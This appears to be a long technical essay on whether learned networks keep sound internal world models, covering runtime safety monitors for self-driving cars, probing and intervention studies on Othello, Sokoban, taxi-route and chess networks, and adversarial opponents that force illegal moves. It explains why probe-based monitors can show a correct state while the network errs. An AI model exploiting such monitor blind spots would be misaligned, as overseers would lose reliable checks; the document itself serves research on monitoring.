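The main objection to runtime monitors is that they need to know the current state. RSS takes the speed of the car in front as an input, and in a self-driving car that figure usually comes from learned perception. If perception gives the speed as 20 m/s when it is really 10 m/s, the formula gives a safe gap of 22 m instead of the correct 41 m. If perception misses the car altogether, the monitor lets the planner continue at full speed. Könighofer and colleagues accept that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

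Sha's own requirements support the objection, because one of them is that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part. A monitor that takes its inputs from the network it supervises doesn't meet this requirement, however carefully engineers have proved its rules. The aviation examples largely avoid the problem because an aircraft's instruments measure its speed and altitude directly. Auto GCAS can also find the ground on a stored map, but a car can't find pedestrians that way.

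One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. This works less well if both sets of sensors can fail for the same reason, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the radar, both systems will miss at least one obstacle in a million, a hundred times as many as if their failures were independent. Mobileye has promoted pairing a camera system with a separate one based on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Sensors that work on different principles should share fewer weaknesses, but only testing can show how many they still share.

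The monitor can also have a simpler task than the main network. It doesn't have to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian if it can detect that something solid is in the way, which lidar measures fairly directly. This simpler check produces more false alarms, since a cloud of steam or a plastic bag may also look solid, and sudden braking can cause a crash.

A safety margin can allow for small perception errors, but not for an object that perception has missed completely. If the estimated speed of the car in front could be wrong by 3 m/s, the monitor can assume the worst case of 17 m/s and require a gap of 29 m instead of 22 m.

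Companies also keep their cars out of conditions in which they don't trust the system. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. Asked why they couldn't run later, Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data listed no Waymo crashes linked to freeway construction in Phoenix. Such restrictions reduce coverage, but they can protect people from a perception failure that no monitor in the car would catch, as long as the company discovers the weakness in time.

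## Does the network use the state that a probe can read from it?

An end-to-end driving network has no list of road users that investigators could check after a crash, but a probe might supply one. If it could read from the network's internal activity that a cyclist was ahead, investigators could find out whether the network had detected the cyclist, and a runtime monitor could use the same reading while the car was moving. This would help only if the car's steering and braking depended on the information that the probe reads. A network could represent the cyclist accurately and still compute the car's path without using that information.

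The evidence can therefore support three increasingly strong claims. A fact is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the network's activity. It is *used* if changing the network's representation of it changes the output in the way the new fact requires. It is *used correctly everywhere* if the network keeps that representation accurate and uses it properly for every valid input, including unfamiliar ones. Engineers who want soundness need a state that the network uses correctly everywhere, but most experiments only test whether it is readable or used.

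### Training a probe

OthelloGPT, the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, has eight layers, each of which turns the game so far into a list of 512 numbers. To train a probe, researchers run the unchanged network on many games and record the list from one layer after each move. An ordinary program works out the true board, so they can pair each list with the contents of a given square. They train the probe, a classifier that predicts the square's contents from the list, on most of these pairs and test it on the rest.

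A linear probe gives each possible answer (black, white or empty) a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has an extra step. It first computes a set of weighted sums, replaces any negative ones with zero, and then computes the scores from the results. If h is the list of numbers and each W is a table of weights that training adjusts, the scores are

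linear: W h

nonlinear: W₁ max(0, W₂ h)

The extra step lets a nonlinear probe recognise combinations such as "exactly one of these two things is true", which no weighted sum can express. It also makes the probe's success harder to interpret. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that OthelloGPT's activity might record only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that list, even if the network never did.

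### When the probe does the work

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to sort each word in a sentence into one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a *control task*, which gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always belong to category 12. ELMo could not have learned these categories, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

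| Probe | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, so we can't tell from that accuracy how much each can memorise. Shrinking the nonlinear probe from 1,000 units to 10 made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy.

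Control tasks work well for facts about single words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that it is less clear how to design them for facts about whole sentences, and the same is true for board positions. Researchers can instead train the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, or on the raw input. If the probe does nearly as well there, training the network has added little that the probe needs.

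A network can encode a property without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property, but high selectivity does not show that the network uses it.

### Information that a network ignores

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read a property from a network even when that property is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. The others were trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Ravichander and colleagues then used probes to read the tense of new sentences from each network's activity. For the simplest design, the probes were right 82.2% of the time when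 training used only the past tense and 82.4% when it used mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of this information came from outside the task. The networks started with a list of numbers for each word, learned from other text, and these lists already reflected tense. When the networks started with random numbers instead, the simplest network's score on the ordinary training data fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That is still above chance, so some information about tense built up without the pre-learned lists.

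Belinkov traces the problem to the way researchers build probes. They train the probe after the network, and the probe's training does not depend on how the network uses its activity. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers therefore need to intervene on the network. Early interventions on language models gave mixed results. In one experiment, adjusting the activity with a probe's help improved a model's grammar on difficult sentences. In another, removing properties that probes could read did not always harm the model's performance much.

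A network may also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the activity for the objects, yet changing that activity changed the network's answer. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the same places, but changing the activity there had no effect.

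### Editing the board in OthelloGPT

The first experiment on OthelloGPT combined probes with interventions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) first checked that the network had not simply memorised games. They trained a copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. On test games with all four openings, the copy's top guess was illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original.

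Linear probes read the board poorly, with an error of at least 20% at every layer. About 47% of squares hold a disc on average, so a probe that could tell which squares were empty but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes had evidently detected little more than which squares were empty. Nonlinear probes did far better, with an error of 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, their error never fell below 25%, which is good evidence that the probes weren't computing the whole board from the moves themselves.

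To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated this from a middle layer to the last, because later layers can also use earlier activity that the edit did not change. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed nine moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top nine predictions.

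Across 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. Across another 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Each wrong move counts as two errors, since it also pushes a legal move out of the list. Therefore, at most 6% of the possible boards and 3% of the impossible ones had a wrong move after the edit.

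The impossible boards are the most convincing part of the experiment. They could not have appeared in training or resulted from any list of legal moves, so the network could not have memorised the right answers for them. It must have worked out the legal moves at least partly from the board that the probe had found.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The failure of linear probes turned out to depend on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move. The best accuracy of each kind of probe was:

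| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the network's task. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules for a legal move are the same for each, so legality depends only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. A linear probe cannot express this combination, so the nonlinear probes had probably been translating "mine" and "yours" into colours themselves. The worry about powerful probes was therefore partly right, although the network did represent the board.

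Linear probes also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine" on that square, to the activity at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 per board to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had searched for a change that produced the desired probe output. Such a search might find a complicated change with side effects, which is less likely when adding a single direction.

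These experiments show that OthelloGPT uses its board, but not that it always relies on it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became readable with the layer at which the legal moves were first all correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked in this part of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may therefore have several ways of finding legal moves and combine their results.

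The probes' accuracy also dropped near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network had stopped tracking the board accurately because it had another method, or had learned another method because the board was too hard to track. Either way, OthelloGPT doesn't use a correct board everywhere, and the overlapping rules that fill in the board are only usually right.

### A readable board that does not drive the moves

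Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained smaller versions of OthelloGPT in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). The smallest had one layer instead of eight, but about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe could read about 91% of the squares from that layer, roughly as many as from the first layer of the full network.

The intervention compared two possible next moves in the same game. The researchers let the network process one move, changed its activity to match the board that the other move would have produced, and checked whether its predictions now resembled those for the other move. They did in a network with four layers. The edit had little effect in the one-layer network, which did not use the board even though a probe could read it from the network's activity.

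One likely reason is that the board appears too late for the network to use it. After the last layer, the network's only remaining step is close to a weighted sum of the activity. A weighted sum can't determine whether a move is legal, because that depends on a combination of squares. Similarly, in the full eight-layer network, probes were about 99.5% accurate at the last two layers, but edits there did not affect its moves. Edits worked best in the middle layers, which had several layers after them.

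In a more recent example, Rodrigues and Kang (2026, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*) studied a network that solves Sudoku by revising its answer up to 16 times. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke one of the rules, for instance by repeating a digit in its row. But removing the direction that a probe relied on changed the network's performance no more than removing a random direction.

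This result leaves open whether the network uses the information about broken rules that a probe can read from it. The network may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy does little harm. Its activity as a whole clearly mattered, since erasing the part that held the developing solution lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation across many directions instead of relying on a few.

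### Planning in a Sokoban agent

A board position counts only as a map on Andreas's scale, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not establish whether an agent plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for direct evidence of planning inside an agent with no explicit model.

In this version of Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and runs through them three times before each move. Its designers gave it no simulator or search algorithm, and it learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

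Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers for a single square. Such a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle by itself. Similar probes given the raw board did much worse.

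Together, the readings for all 64 squares form a map of the routes that the agent will take. The researchers could watch several routes develop at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles, the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

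The researchers then tried to redirect the agent. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

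| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between attempts. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The result for boxes at layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent uses its plan, but the result at layer 3 would be hard to explain if it didn't.

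Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of the agent abandoning bad routes.

### From reading the plan to finding the mechanism

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of another network with the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The paper finds that 59 of them store the plan directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the box or the agent will move right from there.

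Erasing what these 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels erased, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the 59 plan channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

They also found how the network extends a plan. One set of weights extends a planned move to the right to the next square on the right, and other weights do the same for other directions and for turns. Walls produce negative values that stop a route from passing through them. These values can travel back along the route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. The weights therefore encode where each move leads and which moves are impossible, which is part of a transition function. This is better evidence that the agent predicts consequences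 than examples of it changing routes.

Knowing the channels also helped Taufeeque and colleagues change the agent's next move. They succeeded 86.3% of the time by editing the box channels and 82.5% of the time with probes for the boxes' paths. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not affect the agent's moves. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

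The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans for long routes on a 40-by-40 board were unstable. The researchers got it to solve one such puzzle by making the weights that extend a route 1.4 times as strong. The rule for extending a route was right for the larger board, but the signal was too weak to carry it that far. A search algorithm written for Sokoban would not need to be readjusted for a longer route, although the search might take much longer.

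### What would settle the question for a given system

For the driving network, engineers could train a simple probe to read the cyclist's position and compare it with probes on an untrained network and on the raw camera images. They could then replay recorded journeys and edit the position encoded in the network. If the network uses this position, moving the cyclist from the kerb into the car's lane should make the car brake, and erasing a cyclist who is really there should make it stop giving way. The engineers should write down the expected response before each edit and compare the results with those of random edits of the same size. If an edit has no effect, they should look for other copies of the information before concluding that the network ignores it.

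The probe's mistakes on ordinary journeys are also informative. If the probe misses a cyclist and the car brakes anyway, either the probe is inaccurate or the network has another way of detecting cyclists, just as OthelloGPT has other ways of finding legal moves. In both cases, a monitor that relied on the probe would miss some of what the network was responding to.

Edits of this kind can show that the network uses the cyclist's position in the conditions that the engineers tested, but not that it does so everywhere. If 1,000 edits all worked, the true failure rate for similar edits could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit would not apply to snow or an unusual vehicle unless the tests included them.

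A stronger claim would need an explanation of the mechanism that holds for every valid input, like the proof for the counter on five cells. The work on Sokoban comes closer to this than the experiments that only edit activity, because it explains weights that apply to every square of every board. But it only partly explains a small network in a simple world. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so they could not rule out that those channels sometimes override the plan.

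## Does the learned model stay correct on unfamiliar inputs?

The edits to OthelloGPT's internal board show that the network uses that board in the games researchers tried. To find out whether such a model stays correct elsewhere, researchers have to test a network in situations unlike its training data. They also need a world whose exact rules they know, such as a street map or a board game, so that mistakes are indisputable.

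### Same state, same future

On the walker's line of five cells, "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both end in cell 2, so a model that tracks the state has to allow the same further moves after both walks. Vafa and colleagues tested for this in their 2024 paper. They take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations that the network treats as possible after the first, and check whether it also allows all 30 after the second. A single mismatch counts as a failure. The share of pairs that pass is called the *compression* score because a good model compresses many histories into one state.

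Their *distinction* test uses histories that lead to different states, such as cells 3 and 4. For each pair of states, they list the shortest sequences that are legal from one but not the other, and measure how many the network correctly accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. As with the two measures in the inductive bias probe, each score is hard to interpret without the other.

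A network usually gives even illegal moves a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues set a 1% threshold for counting a move as possible.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but never the map. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

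On new trips, all three networks gave valid directions at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network really were the shortest. A probe could read the current intersection from each network more than 90% of the time. Results were less favorable on the state tests and on a detour test, in which the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

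| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

A driver using either of the first two networks would soon get lost if roads were occasionally closed. The random-walk network did much better, but its share of valid rides fell to 51% when three-quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turn it rated least likely.

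Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each network's directions. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one fitted the directions. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted such errors into correct routes at the same rate, the algorithm produced a map much closer to the real one.

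But the compression score depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction, much closer to what a coherent model would get. At one in a million, compression rose to 0.99 but distinction fell to 0.11.

The same tests separated two Othello networks that had looked equally good. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The first completed at least 96% of games legally however many detours the researchers forced. The second completed only 5% legally when they replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games provide little evidence about what the rules allow.

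### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk taxi network and reached a different diagnosis, concluding that its map was highly accurate. They identified a direction in the network's activity for each intersection and could then read the taxi's position almost perfectly. In 200 test scenes, they replaced the direction for the taxi's position with the one for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The network also represented where most streets lead.

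The network made errors because it sometimes misidentified the taxi's location. At each step, it has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover.

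The signal weakened most on rides unlike those in training. The typical training ride began 9 moves from its destination, while the rides used to produce the strange map typically began 32 moves away. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride, with at least 20 still to go, made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

This also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the network had the correct position at the end of both routes. It went wrong later, during the long continuations. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

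A network with an incoherent map would need retraining, but one that loses its place might only need help tracking its position. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the signal for the true intersection after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The network still made errors, however, and the correction required a separate program that always knew where the taxi was. The new diagnosis also doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest routes. Using the same method, the researchers could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in that network, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk one.

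### An opponent that searches for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built a chess opponent that searches directly for ways to make the network err. This is less crude than forcing the turn that a network considers least likely. They test soundness on the network's top choice alone, so they don't need a probability threshold.

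The researchers trained 24 networks, each with 86 million adjustable numbers, by applying four methods to six collections of chess games. Three collections contained random legal games. The other three contained high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games played by the chess program Stockfish, and human games from the website Lichess. The first method trained the network to predict the next move in the usual way. The second trained it to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, which teaches the rules more directly. The third and fourth methods repeated the first two but also trained a board probe together with the network.

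The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. If mistakes were independent, these networks would make 40 moves without an illegal one in 90% to 99% of games.

The opponent plays White. For each legal move available, it checks the probability that the network would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. Each test game started with ten moves from the network's training data, five per player, before the opponent took over. Against each of the 12 networks trained on random games, the opponent forced a mistake in at least 97% of games. This took 7 to 35 seconds per game on a single graphics processor.

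A variant of the opponent adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the likeliest. It produced these results for the networks without a jointly trained probe:

| Training games | Taught the next move: legal in ordinary games | Forced mistakes | Taught all legal moves: legal in ordinary games | Forced mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 100% | 95.39% | 100% |
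| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40% | 100% | 96.71% | 100% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

The network with the best record in ordinary games, at 99.98%, made a mistake in 95% of games against this opponent.

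We can learn little about the network's board from some of these mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity also counted it as a success for the opponent when the network wrongly declared the game over. Such cases made up about half of the original opponent's successes against the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, but illegal moves were much more common for most networks.

Other mistakes came from the length of the game. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, especially those taught all legal moves. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the 99.98% network made a mistake in 91% of games, which lasted about 130 moves on average after the opening. This failure is less subtle than confusion about the pieces, but a chess program with written rules avoids it because it applies them the same way at move 151 as at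 move 150.

### From familiar openings to random ones

The next-move network trained on Lichess games looked the most robust. The original opponent forced a mistake in only about 39% of its games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network was good at staying in familiar territory, because it predicts sensible moves and sensible moves lead to positions like those in its training data. They tested this by starting games with random legal moves:

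| Opening | Searching opponent | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar moves | 39% | 11% |
| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so part of the rise may come from the longer history rather than the unfamiliar positions. Testing familiar openings of 60 moves would have separated the two effects.

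The results for the random opponent are the most relevant outside games. Few environments are set up to exploit a system's weaknesses, but many produce unusual conditions by chance, such as a storm more extreme than any in a weather model's training data. Random play alone made a network whose moves were 99.85% legal in ordinary games fail in half of its games against this opponent.

### A correct board and an illegal move

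Balogh and Jelasity hoped to encourage the network to track the pieces by training a board probe together with it. For the Lichess next-move network, the probe's accuracy rose from 97% to nearly 100%. But the share of games in which the searching opponent forced a mistake fell only from 39% to about 35% after familiar openings, and from 86% to 80% after 60 random moves.

They also built an opponent that chose its moves to make the probe misread the board. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, corrupting that board should have produced illegal moves. The opponent made the probes less accurate, but it forced an illegal move in only about 6% of games against the Lichess next-move network. In the version with the jointly trained probe, 98% of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

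Another measurement gave a similar result. The final layer's activity is a list of 768 numbers, and one can calculate which small change to these numbers would most improve the network's move prediction and which would most improve the probe's reading of the board. In all 24 networks, the two changes were nearly perpendicular on average, so a step that helped one task did almost nothing for the other. However, two random directions in 768 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular.

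These findings may differ from the successful edits to OthelloGPT because the experiments looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and edits to OthelloGPT worked in the middle layers but not in the last ones. The chess networks may also use a board at an earlier layer, but only edits there could show whether they do. Even so, a runtime monitor built from a probe can mislead, because one on the last layer of these networks would have shown a correct board while the network broke the rules.

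The Othello edits also didn't include a search for the boards most likely to cause errors. Such a search might have found some errors, since the taxi network responded correctly to most edits of its position but still lost track of where it was on long rides.

### How much the training data matters

More training data helped in the chess study. When next-move networks trained on random games played a random opponent, they made a mistake in 95% of games after training on 500,000 games, 85% after 2 million and 67% after 10 million. The searching opponent still had a 97% success rate against the network trained on the most games.

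Variety appears to matter more than quantity in the taxi study. The random walks were the largest collection, with 91 million routes. But the network trained on 31 million routes with simulated traffic did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, even though it had ten times as many routes to learn from. The simulated-traffic network was also the same size as the random-walk network, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers.

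Chess complicates this conclusion, because the searching opponent did better against networks trained on random games than against the Lichess next-move network, even after 60 random moves. This is probably because random play makes all legal moves about equally likely, so the network's top choice leads by only a small margin and an illegal move can overtake it more easily. When Balogh and Jelasity compared all the moves each network treated as possible with the legal moves, the networks trained on random games matched the rules better, even though they were easier to push into a mistake.

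Changing what the network learns to predict also helps somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They also trained one of the networks to predict its next internal state from its present state and the next turn. Its compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. With random detours at 75% of turns, it produced valid rides 95% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The map drawn from its directions still contained some false streets. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the shortest routes when networks learn to predict several turns ahead, but its detour test replaced only 1% of turns.

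### When the network can see the board

The taxi and chess networks had to work out the present state from a list of moves. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) instead gave a network the current position. The network had 270 million parameters and learned from more than 500 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The researchers excluded certain kinds of positions from training, such as those with three white queens, and later tested the network on them.

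The network always chose a legal move on familiar positions, and did so at least 96% of the time on most kinds of unfamiliar ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it chose a legal move 90% of the time. In one set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which have to stay where they are to protect the king. It made this mistake in four of the 342 cases with a pinned piece.

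This is good evidence that a network can apply rules to positions it was not trained on, and it suggests that much of the trouble in the other studies comes from keeping track of the state. The comparison is imperfect because this network was also larger and had different training data, and nobody searched for its worst positions. In full games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, 0.64% of its moves were still illegal. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, more than one game in five would contain an illegal move within 40 moves.

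### What small networks can and cannot show

All these networks are small by current standards, and each learned a single artificial world from scratch, so we can't use their failure rates to estimate how often a much larger model would fail. The failures occur in more than one design, though. Balogh and Jelasity repeated their study with 24 networks of the same size based on LLaMA, a more recent design, and found them even less sound. The searching opponent forced a mistake in 66% of games against the Lichess next-move version.

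Making a network larger does not reliably help either. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large taxi network with a much narrower one that had also learned from random walks. The narrower network completed 96.7% of test rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the large one, and handled detours better. A network's design may matter as much as its size. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, provides a set of random legal games on which researchers can compare designs.

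A larger network might also withstand the searching opponent without being sound, since a single forced mistake proves a network unsound and a different attack might still force one. For the Lichess next-move network, the opponent that tried to mislead the probe would have suggested a failure rate of 6%. The rate for the same network rose to 39% with the searching opponent, 48% with its variant, and 86% with random openings.

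## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The taxi and chess networks each learned one artificial world whose rules researchers knew exactly. Large language models learn from a vast range of text, and nobody can write down the rules of everything that text describes, so researchers can't test a language model's whole world model for soundness. They can look inside the model for particular facts, or describe a small world with known rules in a *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and test the model on that world.

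### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of almost 40,000 places from the internal activity of Llama-2 models as they processed the places' names. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. Similar probes could read when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out. The probes were more accurate on the largest model than on the smallest for every dataset.

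The probes might have supplied part of the map themselves. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn where each country's centre is and put all of that country's places there. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country out of the training data and tested the probes on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised this error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography.

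They also found a single unit in the smallest model that tracked release dates. Fixing this unit at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a famous song, film and book, so the model uses at least some of this information. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since recovered both dates and places from the same model with a more flexible probe. But putting ten random tokens in front of a name made the probes much less accurate, so the representations were not entirely stable. Facts about where places are also don't predict what happens next, so these representations count as a map on Andreas's scale.

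### A grid that the model has to work out

Places have fixed locations, and the training text mentions many of them repeatedly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a world they first encounter in a prompt, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The researchers put 16 or 25 unrelated words on a square grid, one in each cell, and moved at random between neighbouring cells. The prompt listed the words in the order of this walk but never showed the grid. In another version, the words formed a line and the prompt listed pairs of neighbours.

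As the list gets longer, a model's internal activity comes to mirror the grid, so that neighbouring words have similar activity. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding in four models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2. They then asked the models to name a word that could come next. The models did this reliably when the list began their own answer and they only had to continue it. They often failed when the same list was in the user's message, although their activity mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases.

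A harder test followed the walk with examples of a rule such as "move two cells down". If "wing" was two cells below "city", one example would pair "city" with "wing". The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The examples show which way is down, which the model can't tell from the walk alone.

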